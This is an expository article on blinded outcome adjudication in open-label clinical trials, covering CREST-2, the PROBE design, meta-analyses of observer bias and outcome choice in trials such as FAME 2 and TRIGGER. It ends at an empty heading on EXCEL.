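# Blinded endpoint adjudication when the intervention cannot be hidden

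## What can still be blinded when the treatment cannot

In a clinical trial with blinded endpoint adjudication, people who do not know which treatment a patient received read the patient's records and decide whether the outcome under study, the endpoint, occurred. They might decide, for example, whether a spell of numbness was a stroke. Trialists use the method mostly in open-label trials, where patients and their clinicians know who got which treatment. Some trials are open-label to save money, but often there is no alternative, because nobody can hide an operation from the surgeon who performs it. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, can use the same arrangement, because the researchers who build a method have to know about it but the people or models that grade its results do not.

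### Who knows the treatment in a trial of surgery

The carotid arteries carry blood up the neck to the brain. When fatty deposits narrow one of them, a surgeon can open the artery and clear it (carotid endarterectomy). The alternative is to rely on tablets against high blood pressure, cholesterol and clotting. Brott, Howard and Meschia (2025) compared the two approaches in one of the paired CREST-2 trials. All 1240 patients had a severely narrowed artery and no recent stroke symptoms. All were to receive the same intensive medical treatment, and 617 were randomly assigned to surgery as well. The main outcome was any stroke or death in the first 44 days, or a later stroke, up to four years, from blocked blood flow on the same side as the narrowed artery. The four-year rate was 3.7% with surgery and 5.3% without, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.24).

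The companion trial tested a stent, a mesh tube that holds the artery open. The rates were 2.8% with the stent and 6.0% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02), but one that rested on few patients. Brott and colleagues calculated that it would lose significance if the medical arm had at least four fewer events or the stenting arm had at least three more. A few borderline cases could shift the counts that much if the person judging them knew which treatment each patient had received and hoped for a particular answer.

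Patients know whether they have had an endarterectomy because it leaves a wound in the neck, and hiding the difference would require cutting the necks of the other patients too. Some trials do use sham operations. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of heat treatment for back pain in which even the surgeons were blinded: they placed a catheter in a spinal disc in every patient, and a separate technician then delivered the heat or did not. The treating clinician has to know who received an endarterectomy, both because the operation cannot be divided that way and because the drugs that prevent clotting differ around the time of the procedure.

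The data collector sees patients at follow-up visits, which in CREST-2 included a standard questionnaire about stroke symptoms and a scored neurological examination. A trial can give this job to someone outside the clinical team, but the visit is usually face to face, so the collector can see the scar or hear from the patient which treatment they had.

An outcome assessor is whoever turns observations of a patient into a recorded outcome. That may be the data collector, the treating doctor, the patient filling in a form, or a committee member who has never met the patient. The committee member is by far the easiest to keep blind. In CREST-2, a stroke-adjudication committee blinded to treatment assignment reviewed every potential stroke. The patients and treating physicians knew the assignments, which Brott and colleagues list as the first limitation of their trials.

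Finally, a trial can blind the analyst by labelling the arms A and B until the analysis is final. Many trials do not do this. *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* examined 179 trials, and in 106 of them it was at first unclear whether the statistician was blinded. After writing to the trialists, the researchers estimated that 33% of drug trials and 42% of the others had a blinded statistician.

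Monaghan and colleagues count eleven groups whose knowledge of the assignment might matter, among them pharmacists, laboratory technicians and the people who write the paper, so a reader learns little from the phrase "double-blind". In one survey they cite, trial authors gave 15 different working definitions of it, and most thought their own was the common one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomized trials, therefore asks trialists to state who was blinded after assignment and how.

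### Biases, errors and the ratio of odds ratios

Randomization assigns patients to the arms of a trial by chance. On average, this makes the arms alike at the start, including in ways nobody has measured. It only works if the doctor enrolling a patient cannot predict the next assignment. Otherwise, a doctor who thinks surgery too risky for a frail patient may delay enrolling that patient until the next assignment is to medical treatment. Allocation concealment means hiding the upcoming assignment, for instance in a central computer or in sealed opaque envelopes. It ends at the moment of assignment, when blinding begins, so a trial of surgery can have perfect allocation concealment even though every patient knows which treatment they received.

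Randomization does not keep the arms alike after patients are assigned. Performance bias is a difference in care or behaviour between arms that comes from knowing the treatment. For example, a nurse who worries about the unoperated patients may ring them more often. Observer bias, which some sources call detection bias, is systematic error in judging outcomes that comes from the same knowledge, as when a neurologist reads a doubtful scan as a stroke because the patient had no surgery. A blinded committee can overrule the neurologist's reading, but it cannot undo the difference in care.

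Observer bias affects a trial's result by causing outcomes to be recorded wrongly. The odds of a stroke are the number of patients who had one divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one arm by the odds in the other. In an invented trial used here as an example, each arm has 120 patients, surgery prevents strokes, and three different sets of people judge the same patients.

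| Who judged | Surgery: stroke / no stroke | Tablets: stroke / no stroke | Odds ratio, surgery to tablets | Divided by the first row's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded committee, no errors | 24 / 96 | 40 / 80 | 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.50 | |
| Doctors who know the treatment | 20 / 100 | 40 / 80 | 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Blinded but careless readers | 30 / 90 | 40 / 80 | 0.33 ÷ 0.50 = 0.67 | 1.33 |

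An odds ratio below 1 favours surgery here. The doctors who know the treatment have dismissed four real strokes in the surgical arm and none in the other. This is differential misclassification, in which the errors differ between arms and bias the estimate. The last column gives the ratio of odds ratios (ROR), which is the effect according to one kind of assessor divided by the effect according to another. Dividing the doctors' 0.40 by the committee's 0.50 gives 0.80, so the doctors made surgery look better than it was. Dividing the other way would give 1.25, so an ROR can't be interpreted without knowing which assessor's odds ratio is the numerator.

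The careless readers miss a quarter of the real strokes and record a stroke in one in eight of the patients who had none, at the same rates in both arms. The tablet arm's total is correct only because its missed and false strokes happen to cancel out. Random misclassification like this usually makes an effect look smaller, and here it moves the odds ratio from 0.50 towards 1. Clear definitions and practised readers prevent these errors, though blinding does not, and a committee can supply both whether or not its members are blind.

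In the three meta-analyses that Monaghan and colleagues cite, observer bias exaggerated the treatment effects in trials by an estimated average of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

### The PROBE design

The Swedish hypertension researchers Hansson, Hedner and Dahlöf named this combination of open treatment and blinded judgement in 1992, in *Prospective Randomized Open Blinded End-point (PROBE) Study*. In a PROBE trial, the investigators settle the treatments and outcomes first, then randomize patients and follow them forward in time. Doctor and patient both know the drug, and the doctor can prescribe more or less as usual. A committee that does not know the assignments decides which patients reached the endpoint. CREST-2 fits this description, although Brott and colleagues call their trials "observer-blinded".

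Hansson and his colleagues claimed that their alternative to the double-blind drug trial would cost less and be closer to ordinary practice, which should make the results easier to apply there. A double-blind trial needs placebos that match the real drug, and it needs two sets of them when the treatments differ in form. To compare a tablet with an injection, every patient must receive both, one of which is a dummy. *Low-dose spironolactone and cardiovascular outcomes in moderate stage chronic kidney disease*, a paper from the PROBE trial BARACK-D, repeats both arguments, but says only that the similarity to usual care "is thought to" make results more applicable. *Cardiovascular clinical trials in Japan* (2009), a review of PROBE trials there, adds that the design makes it easier to recruit patients.

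The third claim is the most important. Hansson, Hedner and Dahlöf considered it obvious that PROBE and double-blind trials should not differ in endpoint evaluation, since a blinded committee does the evaluating. This is hard to dispute as a remark about the moment of judgement, because a committee member who does not know the treatment is in the same position in either kind of trial. But the claim is useful in practice only if it extends to the results, so that a reader can trust the effect estimate from a PROBE trial as much as one from a double-blind trial, which is a much stronger claim. The Japanese review acknowledges the advantages of PROBE but warns that a trial must meet several conditions before its results are accurate. Three assumptions in particular have to hold.

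### What the equivalence claim assumes

The committee has to receive all the cases, but it depends on site investigators, the clinicians and researchers at the participating hospitals, to send them, and they know the treatment. If they investigate dizzy spells more eagerly in one arm, or send fewer doubtful cases from the other, the committee will receive a biased sample, even if it classifies each case without bias. *The Japan Statin Treatment Against Recurrent Stroke (J-STARS)* reports a Japanese trial of a cholesterol-lowering statin after stroke, in which central committees reviewed all reported strokes and other vascular events strictly blind and against written definitions. The paper acknowledges that it was not known how the open treatment had affected reporting from the local centres.

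The committee may also never learn of a stroke if the patient has left the trial. Monaghan and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that, when participants knew their assignment, those in control arms dropped out more often than those on the experimental treatment. CREST-2 had some protection against missed strokes because staff gave every patient the stroke questionnaire on a fixed schedule. Brott and colleagues contrast this with the Oxford Vascular Study, which depended on patients seeking medical attention.

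Care also has to be equal in both arms, apart from the treatment under test. In an open trial, staff know the assignment and so have grounds for treating the arms differently. The committee cannot correct for this, because extra care changes what happens to the patient, not just what is recorded. Even time to death can shift with other treatments and the intensity of follow-up, as Monaghan and colleagues point out. In CREST-2, control of blood pressure and cholesterol was similar across the arms, as was the use of drugs against clotting. But 111 patients (18%) in the medical arm of the surgery trial eventually had a procedure on the artery. The protocol allowed this when symptoms appeared or the narrowing progressed, as good care requires. Patient preference was another common reason, and patients can hardly ask to switch without knowing which treatment they were given. Such switching probably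 makes a difference between the arms harder to find, because the main analysis counts patients in the arm to which they were randomly assigned.

The problem is worse when the endpoint is a decision about care. *Middle meningeal artery embolization for chronic subdural hematoma* reviews four trials of a procedure that blocks an artery feeding a collection of blood on the surface of the brain. One trial, EMBOLISE, counted repeat operations, and the team that decided whether to operate again knew who had had the procedure. Faith in the procedure could make surgeons slower to reoperate, which would make it look better than it is, and extra vigilance could make them quicker, which would make it look worse. The review states these two effects the other way round, which looks like a slip. Another trial, EMPROTECT, used recurrence on a scan, which a blinded independent committee assessed.

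Finally, the records must not reveal the treatment. A committee is no longer blinded if it reads "wound healing well" in a clinic letter. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* reports a test of blinding in IMS III, a stroke trial with the PROBE design, whose assessors had to guess which treatment each patient had received. They were right more often than chance would allow, and their guesses were associated with the disability scores they gave. The assessors may have learned which treatment patients received because they worked at the same hospitals as the treating teams. It is difficult to be sure, because an assessor who believes in a treatment may guess that the patients who did well had received it.

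### The committee and its neighbours

A clinical events committee is a group of independent experts who decide from records whether each possible event meets the trial's written definition. Large trials often have other bodies with similar names or overlapping work, and a reader who confuses them may think a trial has protection that it lacks.

A data monitoring committee reviews the totals for each arm while a trial is running and advises on whether to stop early because a treatment is causing harm or has already been shown to work. Such a committee considers results like those from CREST-2's one planned interim analysis, which came after about a third of the patients had reached four years. Its members may well need to know which arm is which. They do not decide whether an individual patient had a stroke, so their independence does not reduce observer bias.

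An imaging core laboratory reads scans from all the hospitals using a single method and returns measurements. The core at the University of Maryland oversaw the yearly ultrasound examinations in CREST-2. Measuring an artery's width does not establish whether the patient had a stroke, which depends on symptoms and how long they lasted, so the trial also needed its stroke committee. Core readers can also be hard to blind, because a stent is visible on an ultrasound image of the artery.

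An assessor who examines every patient in person can also be blinded. This is common in trials of psychotherapy, where the outcome may be a score from an interview and there is no scan to send anywhere. The risk is that patients reveal their treatment during the interview. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed how such trials handle blinding. Sixteen trials took steps to stop participants from revealing their treatment, mostly by asking them not to mention it, although a patient can still give it away by using an idea learned in therapy. Eleven had a plan for replacing the assessor or re-rating the outcome if the assessor found out. Two of those eleven recorded the interviews so that a new rater could score a version with the clues removed, which is close to how a committee member works from a file. However,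 the in-person assessor sees all the patients who attend, whereas an events committee sees only the cases that somebody has picked out.

### How often open trials use blinded assessment

For a long time, few open trials reported blinding their outcome assessment. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed trials published in four leading general medical journals in 2010. Of 152 trials that were at least partly open, 125 had a main outcome that someone had to assess; most of the others counted deaths from any cause. Assessment was reported as blinded in only 33 of the 125 (26%) and was unblinded in 28 (22%). The other 64 (51%) gave no information, so the true share with blinded assessment may have been much higher.

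Whether trials blinded outcome assessment depended much more on who assessed the outcome than on the kind of outcome. Assessment was blinded in 15 of the 21 trials with an independent assessor, 6 of the 25 where a carer or physician assessed the outcome, and 1 of the 22 where the patient did. Open trials used independent assessors about as often as double-blind trials (17% and 18%), although they have more need of them. Trials of implanted defibrillators, devices that shock a failing heart back into rhythm, also often lacked a reported blinding procedure. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators for primary prevention of death in left ventricular dysfunction* pools eleven trials from 1996 to 2016. None effectively blinded the therapy, and only five reported any procedure for blinding endpoint assessment.

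These figures are old, and Kahan and colleagues noted that their trials predated the 2010 edition of the CONSORT guideline. O'Keeffe examined 52 trials of psychological treatments that leading psychiatry journals published in 2023 and 2024, and found that 44 (85%) reported blinded outcome assessors. She cites 59% for comparable trials from 2017 and 2018, so practice or reporting in that field has probably improved. The 85% is not directly comparable with the 26%, however, and only partly because the specialties differ. In half of the 44 trials, the main outcome was a questionnaire filled in by patients or, in one case, parents. O'Keeffe counts such a trial as blinded if the researcher who collected the form did not know the treatment, whereas Kahan and colleagues would have named the patient as the assessor, and patients generally know whether they have had therapy. Eighteen of the 52 trials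 used ratings by an assessor or clinician, and all eighteen reported that the assessors were blinded, though five did not describe how they maintained the blinding.

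## How much an assessor's knowledge of the treatment changes the result

Blinding outcome assessors takes staff and money, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much results change without it. One way to measure this is to compare treatment effects between trials that blinded their assessors and trials that did not, but those trials will also differ in other ways, such as how well they concealed allocation and how many patients they lost. A trial in which a blinded and a non-blinded assessor judge the same outcome in the same patients avoids this problem. Because the patients, treatment and care are identical, any difference between the treatment effects the two assessors find must come from the assessment.

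*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) describes both approaches as forms of matching. Researchers can compare blinded with non-blinded trials within a meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same clinical question, or compare blinded with non-blinded verdicts within a single trial. Of the 24 studies of trial methods in the review, 20 matched within meta-analyses and only four within trials, because few trials collect both sets of verdicts.

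### Two verdicts on the same patients

In the best-known example, a multiple sclerosis trial, neurologists who knew the treatment assignments found a significant effect of plasma exchange, while those who did not know them found no significant effect. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), warn that this case might be atypical, because the discrepancy came and went between time points and affected only one of the two experimental treatments. They therefore searched for every randomized trial in which both blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same binary outcome, one that either happens or does not, such as a wound failing to heal. They found 25 trials, of which only six had published both sets of results in a usable form. By writing to trialists and searching the US Food and Drug Administration's website,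 they obtained data for 21 trials with 4391 patients.

Fifteen of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure. In a typical trial, a nurse inspected a leg ulcer at the bedside and someone else judged a photograph of it. The reviewers excluded trials in which a blinded committee ruled on non-blinded clinicians' reports, because such a committee often knows the clinicians' verdict or sees only the cases they called events.

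Their RORs, like those of the later studies, divide the non-blinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The odds were of failure, so an ROR below 1 means that non-blinded assessors made the experimental treatment look better. The pooled ROR was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96 (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). Non-blinded assessors therefore lowered the odds ratio by 36% on average. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, non-blinded assessors would find about 0.51.

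Individual RORs varied widely around that average, from 0.02 to 14.4, and the non-blinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21 trials. In one trial with an extreme result in the opposite direction, patients with an eye infection received either an experimental tablet or an infusion of essentially the same drug, and the non-blinded doctors favoured the infusion, perhaps because they trusted it more. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 to correct any individual trial's result. The average is also uncertain. In the 12 trials where they could account for both assessments being of the same patients, the pooled ROR was closer to 1, at 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94).

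In 16 of the 21 trials the two assessors also used different procedures, as with the ulcer and its photograph, so knowledge of the treatment was not the only difference between them. A difference in procedure could produce an ROR below 1 without any observer bias. Suppose that 40 of 100 treated wounds and 50 of 100 untreated ones fail to heal, and that poor photographs make a fifth of the healed wounds look unhealed. The odds ratio is 0.67 at the bedside and 0.72 from the photographs, which gives an ROR of 0.92. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the ROR of 0.64. The five trials that used the same procedure for both assessors had an ROR of 0.72, but the interval (0.27 to 1.92) is too wide to show whether the different procedures affected the result.

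### Why a few patients are enough

The non-blinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded assessors in both arms, especially the experimental arm. They recorded 35% fewer failures in the experimental arm (421 against 649) and 18% fewer in the control arm (563 against 686). If they had been equally lenient in both arms, the effect on the comparison would largely have cancelled out.

In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, would have removed the bias. A hypothetical trial of an ineffective treatment, with 100 patients in each arm, shows how reclassifying so few patients can change the result.

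| How the non-blinded assessor departs from the blinded verdicts | Experimental: failure / success | Control: failure / success | Odds ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No departures | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Clears 6 failures in the experimental arm | 44 / 56 | 50 / 50 | 0.79 | 97% |
| In each arm, clears 11 failures and fails 11 successes | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 78% |

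Clearing six failures in the experimental arm changes the verdict on 3% of the 200 patients. The odds of failure in that arm fall from 50/50 to 44/56, so the treatment appears to reduce the odds by a fifth. In the last row, the assessors disagree about 44 patients (22%), but the errors balance within each arm and the odds ratio doesn't change. The rate of agreement between assessors therefore doesn't show whether a result is biased. In the real trials, assessors disagreed about roughly a fifth of the patients. Most of these disagreements probably cancelled out, and the bias probably came from a small surplus of cleared failures in the experimental arm.

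If an assessor's 3% error rate gives an ineffective treatment an odds ratio of 0.79 in a trial of 200 patients, the confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 1.37, so the result is not statistically significant. With the same error rate in a trial of 2000, the interval narrows to between 0.66 and 0.94, and the treatment appears to have a statistically significant benefit. Recruiting more patients reduces random error but not this bias. When events are rare, even fewer misclassified events can change the result. The stenting result in CREST-2 depended on three or four events.

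### Scales, survival times and the 2025 update

In 2013 the same group studied measurement scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2854 patients, non-blinded assessors shifted the effect towards the experimental treatment by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40), where the standard deviation measures how much patients' scores vary. The blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34, so the shift was 68% of that. The percentage depends heavily on how well the treatment works, since a shift of 0.23 adds 29% to a large effect of 0.8 and more than doubles a small one of 0.2. The most biased trial used a scale on which raters normally agree very well (the reported intraclass correlation was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), so training assessors until they agree is no substitute for blinding them.

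*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) applies the method to outcomes such as the time until a disease gets worse, using the hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two arms. Non-blinded assessors typically exaggerated the hazard ratio by 27% (7% to 43%), though in some special situations they favoured the control treatment by about as much. The range of 27% to 68% that Monaghan and colleagues cite comes from these three reviews.

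An update published in 2025 added newer trials to those in the earlier reviews and combined binary outcomes with scales. It covers 66 trials and pools the 43 that supplied enough data, with 7055 patients. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 29% on average. The bias remained after the newer trials were added, but this is not independent confirmation because many of the trials were also in the earlier reviews.

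The bias was larger in trials of non-drug treatments, which are the hardest to conceal, with an ROR of 0.62 (0.46 to 0.84). It was also larger in trials with industry funding, at 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88). The 2012 review had found a similar contrast, 0.51 in industry-funded trials and 0.88 in the rest. A sponsor's hopes might influence the assessors, but companies also fund particular kinds of trial, so the funding itself may not be the cause.

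Neither the 2012 review nor the 2025 update found a significant association between how subjective an outcome was and the amount of bias, although one would expect more bias where the outcome leaves more to judgement. In the 2012 review, the pooled ROR was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones (P = 0.27 for the association). This is only weak evidence that subjectivity makes no difference, because most of the trials had highly subjective outcomes, leaving few others for comparison, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues had no trial with a clearly objective outcome such as death.

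### Comparisons between different trials

Some large comparisons between trials have found no average bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, drew on 142 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. Hróbjartsson was one of the researchers, so the conflicting findings do not come from rival research groups. The analysis of assessor blinding used 46 meta-analyses containing 397 trials, all with outcomes that an observer had to judge. Assessors were blinded in half the trials. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.86 to 1.18. The ROR was 1.10 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.94 for the least subjective, the reverse of the expected pattern, though both estimates were imprecise.

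In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of drugs rather than their benefits. They compared trials of the same drug at the same dose. Across 858 trials from 155 meta-analyses, they found no average difference in the odds ratios for harm between trials with and without blinded assessors (ratio of odds ratios, or ROR, 1.00, 0.94 to 1.07). Drugs did seem to look safer when patients knew what they were taking, as trials that didn't blind patients had lower odds ratios for harm (ROR 0.68, 0.53 to 0.88).

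*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled twelve between-trial comparisons and obtained an ROR of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) for assessor blinding. The ROR for within-trial comparisons was almost the same, at 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). The only study that had adjusted for other features of the trials gave an ROR of 1.04, and its counts of trials and meta-analyses match those of MetaBLIND. Pitre and colleagues had moderate confidence in the within-trial result, low confidence in the pooled between-trial result and very low confidence in the adjusted one.

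*Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (2024) concludes that non-blinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes. Such overviews can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. For example, the estimate of 0.64 that Page and colleagues give for subjective outcomes is the 2012 result repeated.

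### Why the answers differ

Confounding could affect this comparison, because trials are not randomly assigned to blinded or non-blinded assessment. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Weaker concealment and missing data should make the non-blinded trials look more favourable, which would exaggerate the apparent bias rather than hide it. Adjusting for these weaknesses one at a time left the ROR between 1.02 and 1.04.

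Moustgaard and colleagues suggest a confounder that could work in the other direction and hide bias. Pragmatic trials, which admit a broad range of patients and do little to enforce adherence, may blind less often and also show smaller effects. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.80 in pragmatic trials and 0.70 in tightly controlled trials with blinded assessors. If non-blinded assessment in the pragmatic trials multiplies the odds ratio by 0.875, both groups of trials will show 0.70 and the ROR will be 1.00. To hide a bias of 0.71 in the same way, the true odds ratios would have to be as far apart as 0.85 and 0.60, which seems unlikely for trials of the same treatment.

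Poor reporting could hide more of any effect of unblinded assessment. When a published report never mentioned a placebo or any form of blinding, the MetaBLIND researchers normally assumed that nobody was blinded. When it described a placebo trial as double-blind, they assumed that the assessors were blinded. If half of the supposedly non-blinded trials had blinded assessors, a true ROR of 0.71 would appear as about 0.84. If the assessors in a quarter of the supposedly blinded trials knew the treatment as well, it would appear as about 0.92. Excluding trials of unclear status did not change the result, but the remaining trials still included some classified by these assumptions. The researchers had planned to compare only trials with definite information, but there were too few meta-analyses.

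The study of harms is more likely to have this problem, because Xu and colleagues counted every trial that gave no information as non-blinded. They could compare trials with and without blinded assessors in 155 meta-analyses, but trials with and without blinded patients in only 20, so in most of the 155 the trials probably did not differ in whether patients were blinded. Many of the assessors counted as non-blinded may have worked in double-blind drug trials whose reports did not mention them. Comparing those trials with other double-blind trials would give an ROR close to 1 whatever the effect of knowing the treatment.

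The two designs have also covered different areas of medicine. Only 4 of the 397 trials in the MetaBLIND analysis of assessors tested surgery, whereas most of the trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure. Of the 397 trials, 155 measured outcomes that leave little room for judgement, such as heart rate, and 77 measured highly subjective ones. MetaBLIND included only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and non-blinded trials, which excludes fields where everyone blinds because they think it essential and fields where nobody does.

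Trials with two sets of assessors are also unrepresentative. Investigators may add a second assessor because they expect trouble with the first, which would make the average bias look too large. The bias would look too small if non-blinded assessors took more care because they knew a blinded colleague was judging the same patients. The within-trial reviews are good evidence that knowing the treatment can change verdicts, but weaker evidence of how much it changes them in trials with a single assessor.

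The intervals from the 2025 update and MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.92, so both are compatible with an average exaggeration of roughly 10%. MetaBLIND is evidence against a large average bias across the mix of trials it sampled, about half of which tested drugs. For a surgical trial whose outcome requires judgement, the within-trial evidence is a better guide, and it suggests a bias that could easily change the conclusion. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials keep blinding wherever it is feasible.

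Some trialists compromise by having a blinded assessor re-examine a sample of the patients, to show that the non-blinded verdicts can be trusted. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because such comparisons lack statistical power. If the errors that matter affect 3% of patients, a sample of 50 will contain one or two affected patients.

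## Choosing an outcome that a blinded person can judge

The choice of outcome determines whether a blinded committee can help. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) sets two conditions for preventing bias in assessment. The assessor must not know the treatment, and knowledge of the treatment must not have influenced the information the assessor receives. If an unblinded researcher writes the summary that a committee reads, the researcher may overstate or understate the event, and blinding the committee does not correct this. A suitable outcome is therefore one that a stranger could judge from records that neither the patient nor the treating clinician has shaped.

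| Outcome | What the stranger would read | Who may have shaped it | What a blinded committee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | Death certificate | Nobody | Confirm it, with little left to judge |
| Stroke | Brain scan, examination, account of symptoms | The clinician who wrote the account | Judge it well if the scan is clear, less well if the case rests on the account |
| Fracture healing | Radiograph taken on a fixed date | Nobody | Judge it |
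| Hospital admission | Admission record | The doctor who admitted the patient | Confirm that it happened |
| Repeat procedure | Operation note | The clinician who chose to operate | Confirm that it happened |
| Pain | The patient's own score | The patient | Nothing useful |

A committee can confirm the date of a hospital admission, but that does not remove any bias introduced when a doctor who knew the treatment decided to admit the patient. The decision to operate again raises the same problem, as in the EMBOLISE trial. Kahan and colleagues call such outcomes "not assessed" because they either happen or do not, so an adjudicator has nothing to correct. Patients assess their own pain, and they usually know which treatment they received.

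When the outcome is a treatment decision, investigators can sometimes blind part of that decision. The TAPPS trial compared two ways of draining fluid from around the lungs of cancer patients and sealing the space with talc. Its main outcome was another drainage procedure within 90 days. A committee could have ruled on whether each patient should have had one, but a patient drained too early never develops the symptoms that would have justified the procedure. Handing the decision to a blinded clinician would have put off doctors who wanted a say in their patients' care. Instead, the treating clinician could refer a patient for drainage without a second opinion if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space. Otherwise, a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received had to agree, and the chief investigator, also blinded, settled disagreements.

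This took extra work, because the trial had to keep those colleagues blinded and available. Having a blinded reader measure only the fluid on the X-ray would have been easier, but patients would have learned less about what matters to them, because someone with a little fluid can have much worse symptoms than someone with more.

### Urgent procedures in FAME 2

FAME 2 compared stents plus tablets with tablets alone in 888 patients with stable coronary disease, all with at least one narrowing that a pressure measurement had shown to restrict blood flow. The main endpoint combined death, heart attack and urgent revascularization, an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. *Is FAME 2 a breakthrough for PCI in stable coronary disease?* (Sechtem, 2014) gives early rates of 4.3% with stents and 12.7% with tablets alone for the main endpoint, and 1.6% and 11.1% for urgent revascularization.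 The difference in urgent revascularization (9.5 percentage points) was larger than the difference in the whole endpoint (8.4).

The critics object that the patients on tablets, and their doctors, knew about an untreated narrowed artery. *Coronary Revascularization and Long-Term Survivorship in Chronic Coronary Syndrome* calls urgent revascularization a "soft event" for this reason, and suggests that doctors may have operated too readily after any new chest pain. The endpoint combines all three outcomes that a committee cannot blind: pain that the patient reports, then an admission, then a repeat procedure.

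The investigators guarded against bias with a strict definition and blinded adjudication. According to *Fractional flow reserve-guided management in stable coronary disease and acute myocardial infarction*, a procedure counted only if it followed an urgent, unplanned admission with persistent or increasing symptoms and took place within 24 hours. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* says only that the procedure had to take place during the same hospital stay. Cardiologists who did not know the treatment assignments checked each case.

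These rules exclude a routine procedure relabelled as urgent. They do not help if a doctor sends a stented patient home with the same chest pain that gets an unstented patient admitted, because the stented patient's case never reaches the adjudicators. The definition also accepted symptoms without changes on the electrocardiogram (ECG) or in blood tests, so a patient's pain and a doctor's worry could be enough to meet it.

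Longer follow-up gives the trial firmer support. *Coronary "Microvascular Dysfunction"* reports that stents still halved the risk of the combined endpoint after five years. They had no effect on deaths, but there was a borderline-significant reduction in heart attacks, an outcome that a doctor's worry cannot easily influence. Stents may well have prevented some urgent procedures, but the early sevenfold difference is a poor measure of how many. That difference also led the data monitoring committee to stop recruitment early, which left fewer patients in whom to count the deaths and heart attacks that might have settled the argument.

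### Requiring confirmation of a bleed

When blinding is impossible, investigators can reduce how much the unblinded assessor has to judge. TRIGGER compared two transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Doctors gave blood when haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, fell below 10 grams per decilitre under the liberal policy, or below 8 under the restrictive policy. The investigators randomized whole hospitals, so all the staff in a hospital knew its policy. The main clinical outcome was further bleeding within 28 days.

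In TRIGGER, a blinded committee would have needed pictures of the bleeding, and hospitals could not always take them during emergency endoscopies (examinations with a camera passed down the throat). Without pictures, the committee would have had to rely largely on notes by clinicians who knew the policy. Doctors often diagnose further bleeding from symptoms alone, such as vomiting blood, but TRIGGER counted a bleed only if endoscopy, surgery or radiology confirmed it.

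*Bias was reduced in an open-label trial* (2016), a reanalysis by Kahan and colleagues, measured the effect of this rule. Of the bleeds that clinicians identified from symptoms, examination confirmed 18% in the restrictive arm and 56% in the liberal arm. The odds ratio, restrictive to liberal, was 0.83 (0.50 to 1.37) when the researchers counted every bleed and 0.50 (0.32 to 0.78) when they counted only confirmed bleeds. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) of 1.66. The unconfirmed diagnoses had hidden most of an apparent benefit of the restrictive policy, perhaps because doctors who were withholding transfusions were quicker to suspect a new bleed.

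Requiring confirmation leaves some real bleeds uncounted. Kahan and colleagues thought that TRIGGER had missed very few, in patients too ill to be examined. But unblinded clinicians also decided whom to examine, and the result is sensitive to how they decided. *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* (Kahan and Jairath, 2018) reports that, with symptoms allowed, 42 of 512 patients in the liberal arm and 27 of 393 in the restrictive arm had further bleeding. With confirmation required, the numbers were 31 and 13.

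Together with the percentages, these counts imply that examination confirmed 14 of 25 symptom-identified bleeds in the liberal arm and 3 of 17 in the restrictive arm. If the restrictive hospitals had simply examined suspected bleeds less often, and 56% of theirs were also real, the restrictive arm would have had six or seven more bleeds. The odds ratio, without the published analysis's adjustments, would then have been about 0.81 instead of 0.53. The reanalysis is good evidence that hospitals in the two arms diagnosed bleeding differently. Its estimate of 0.50 is right only if hospitals in both arms were equally ready to examine suspected bleeds. Trialists can check this by recording how many suspected bleeds led to an endoscopy.

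### What counts as a heart attack in EXCEL

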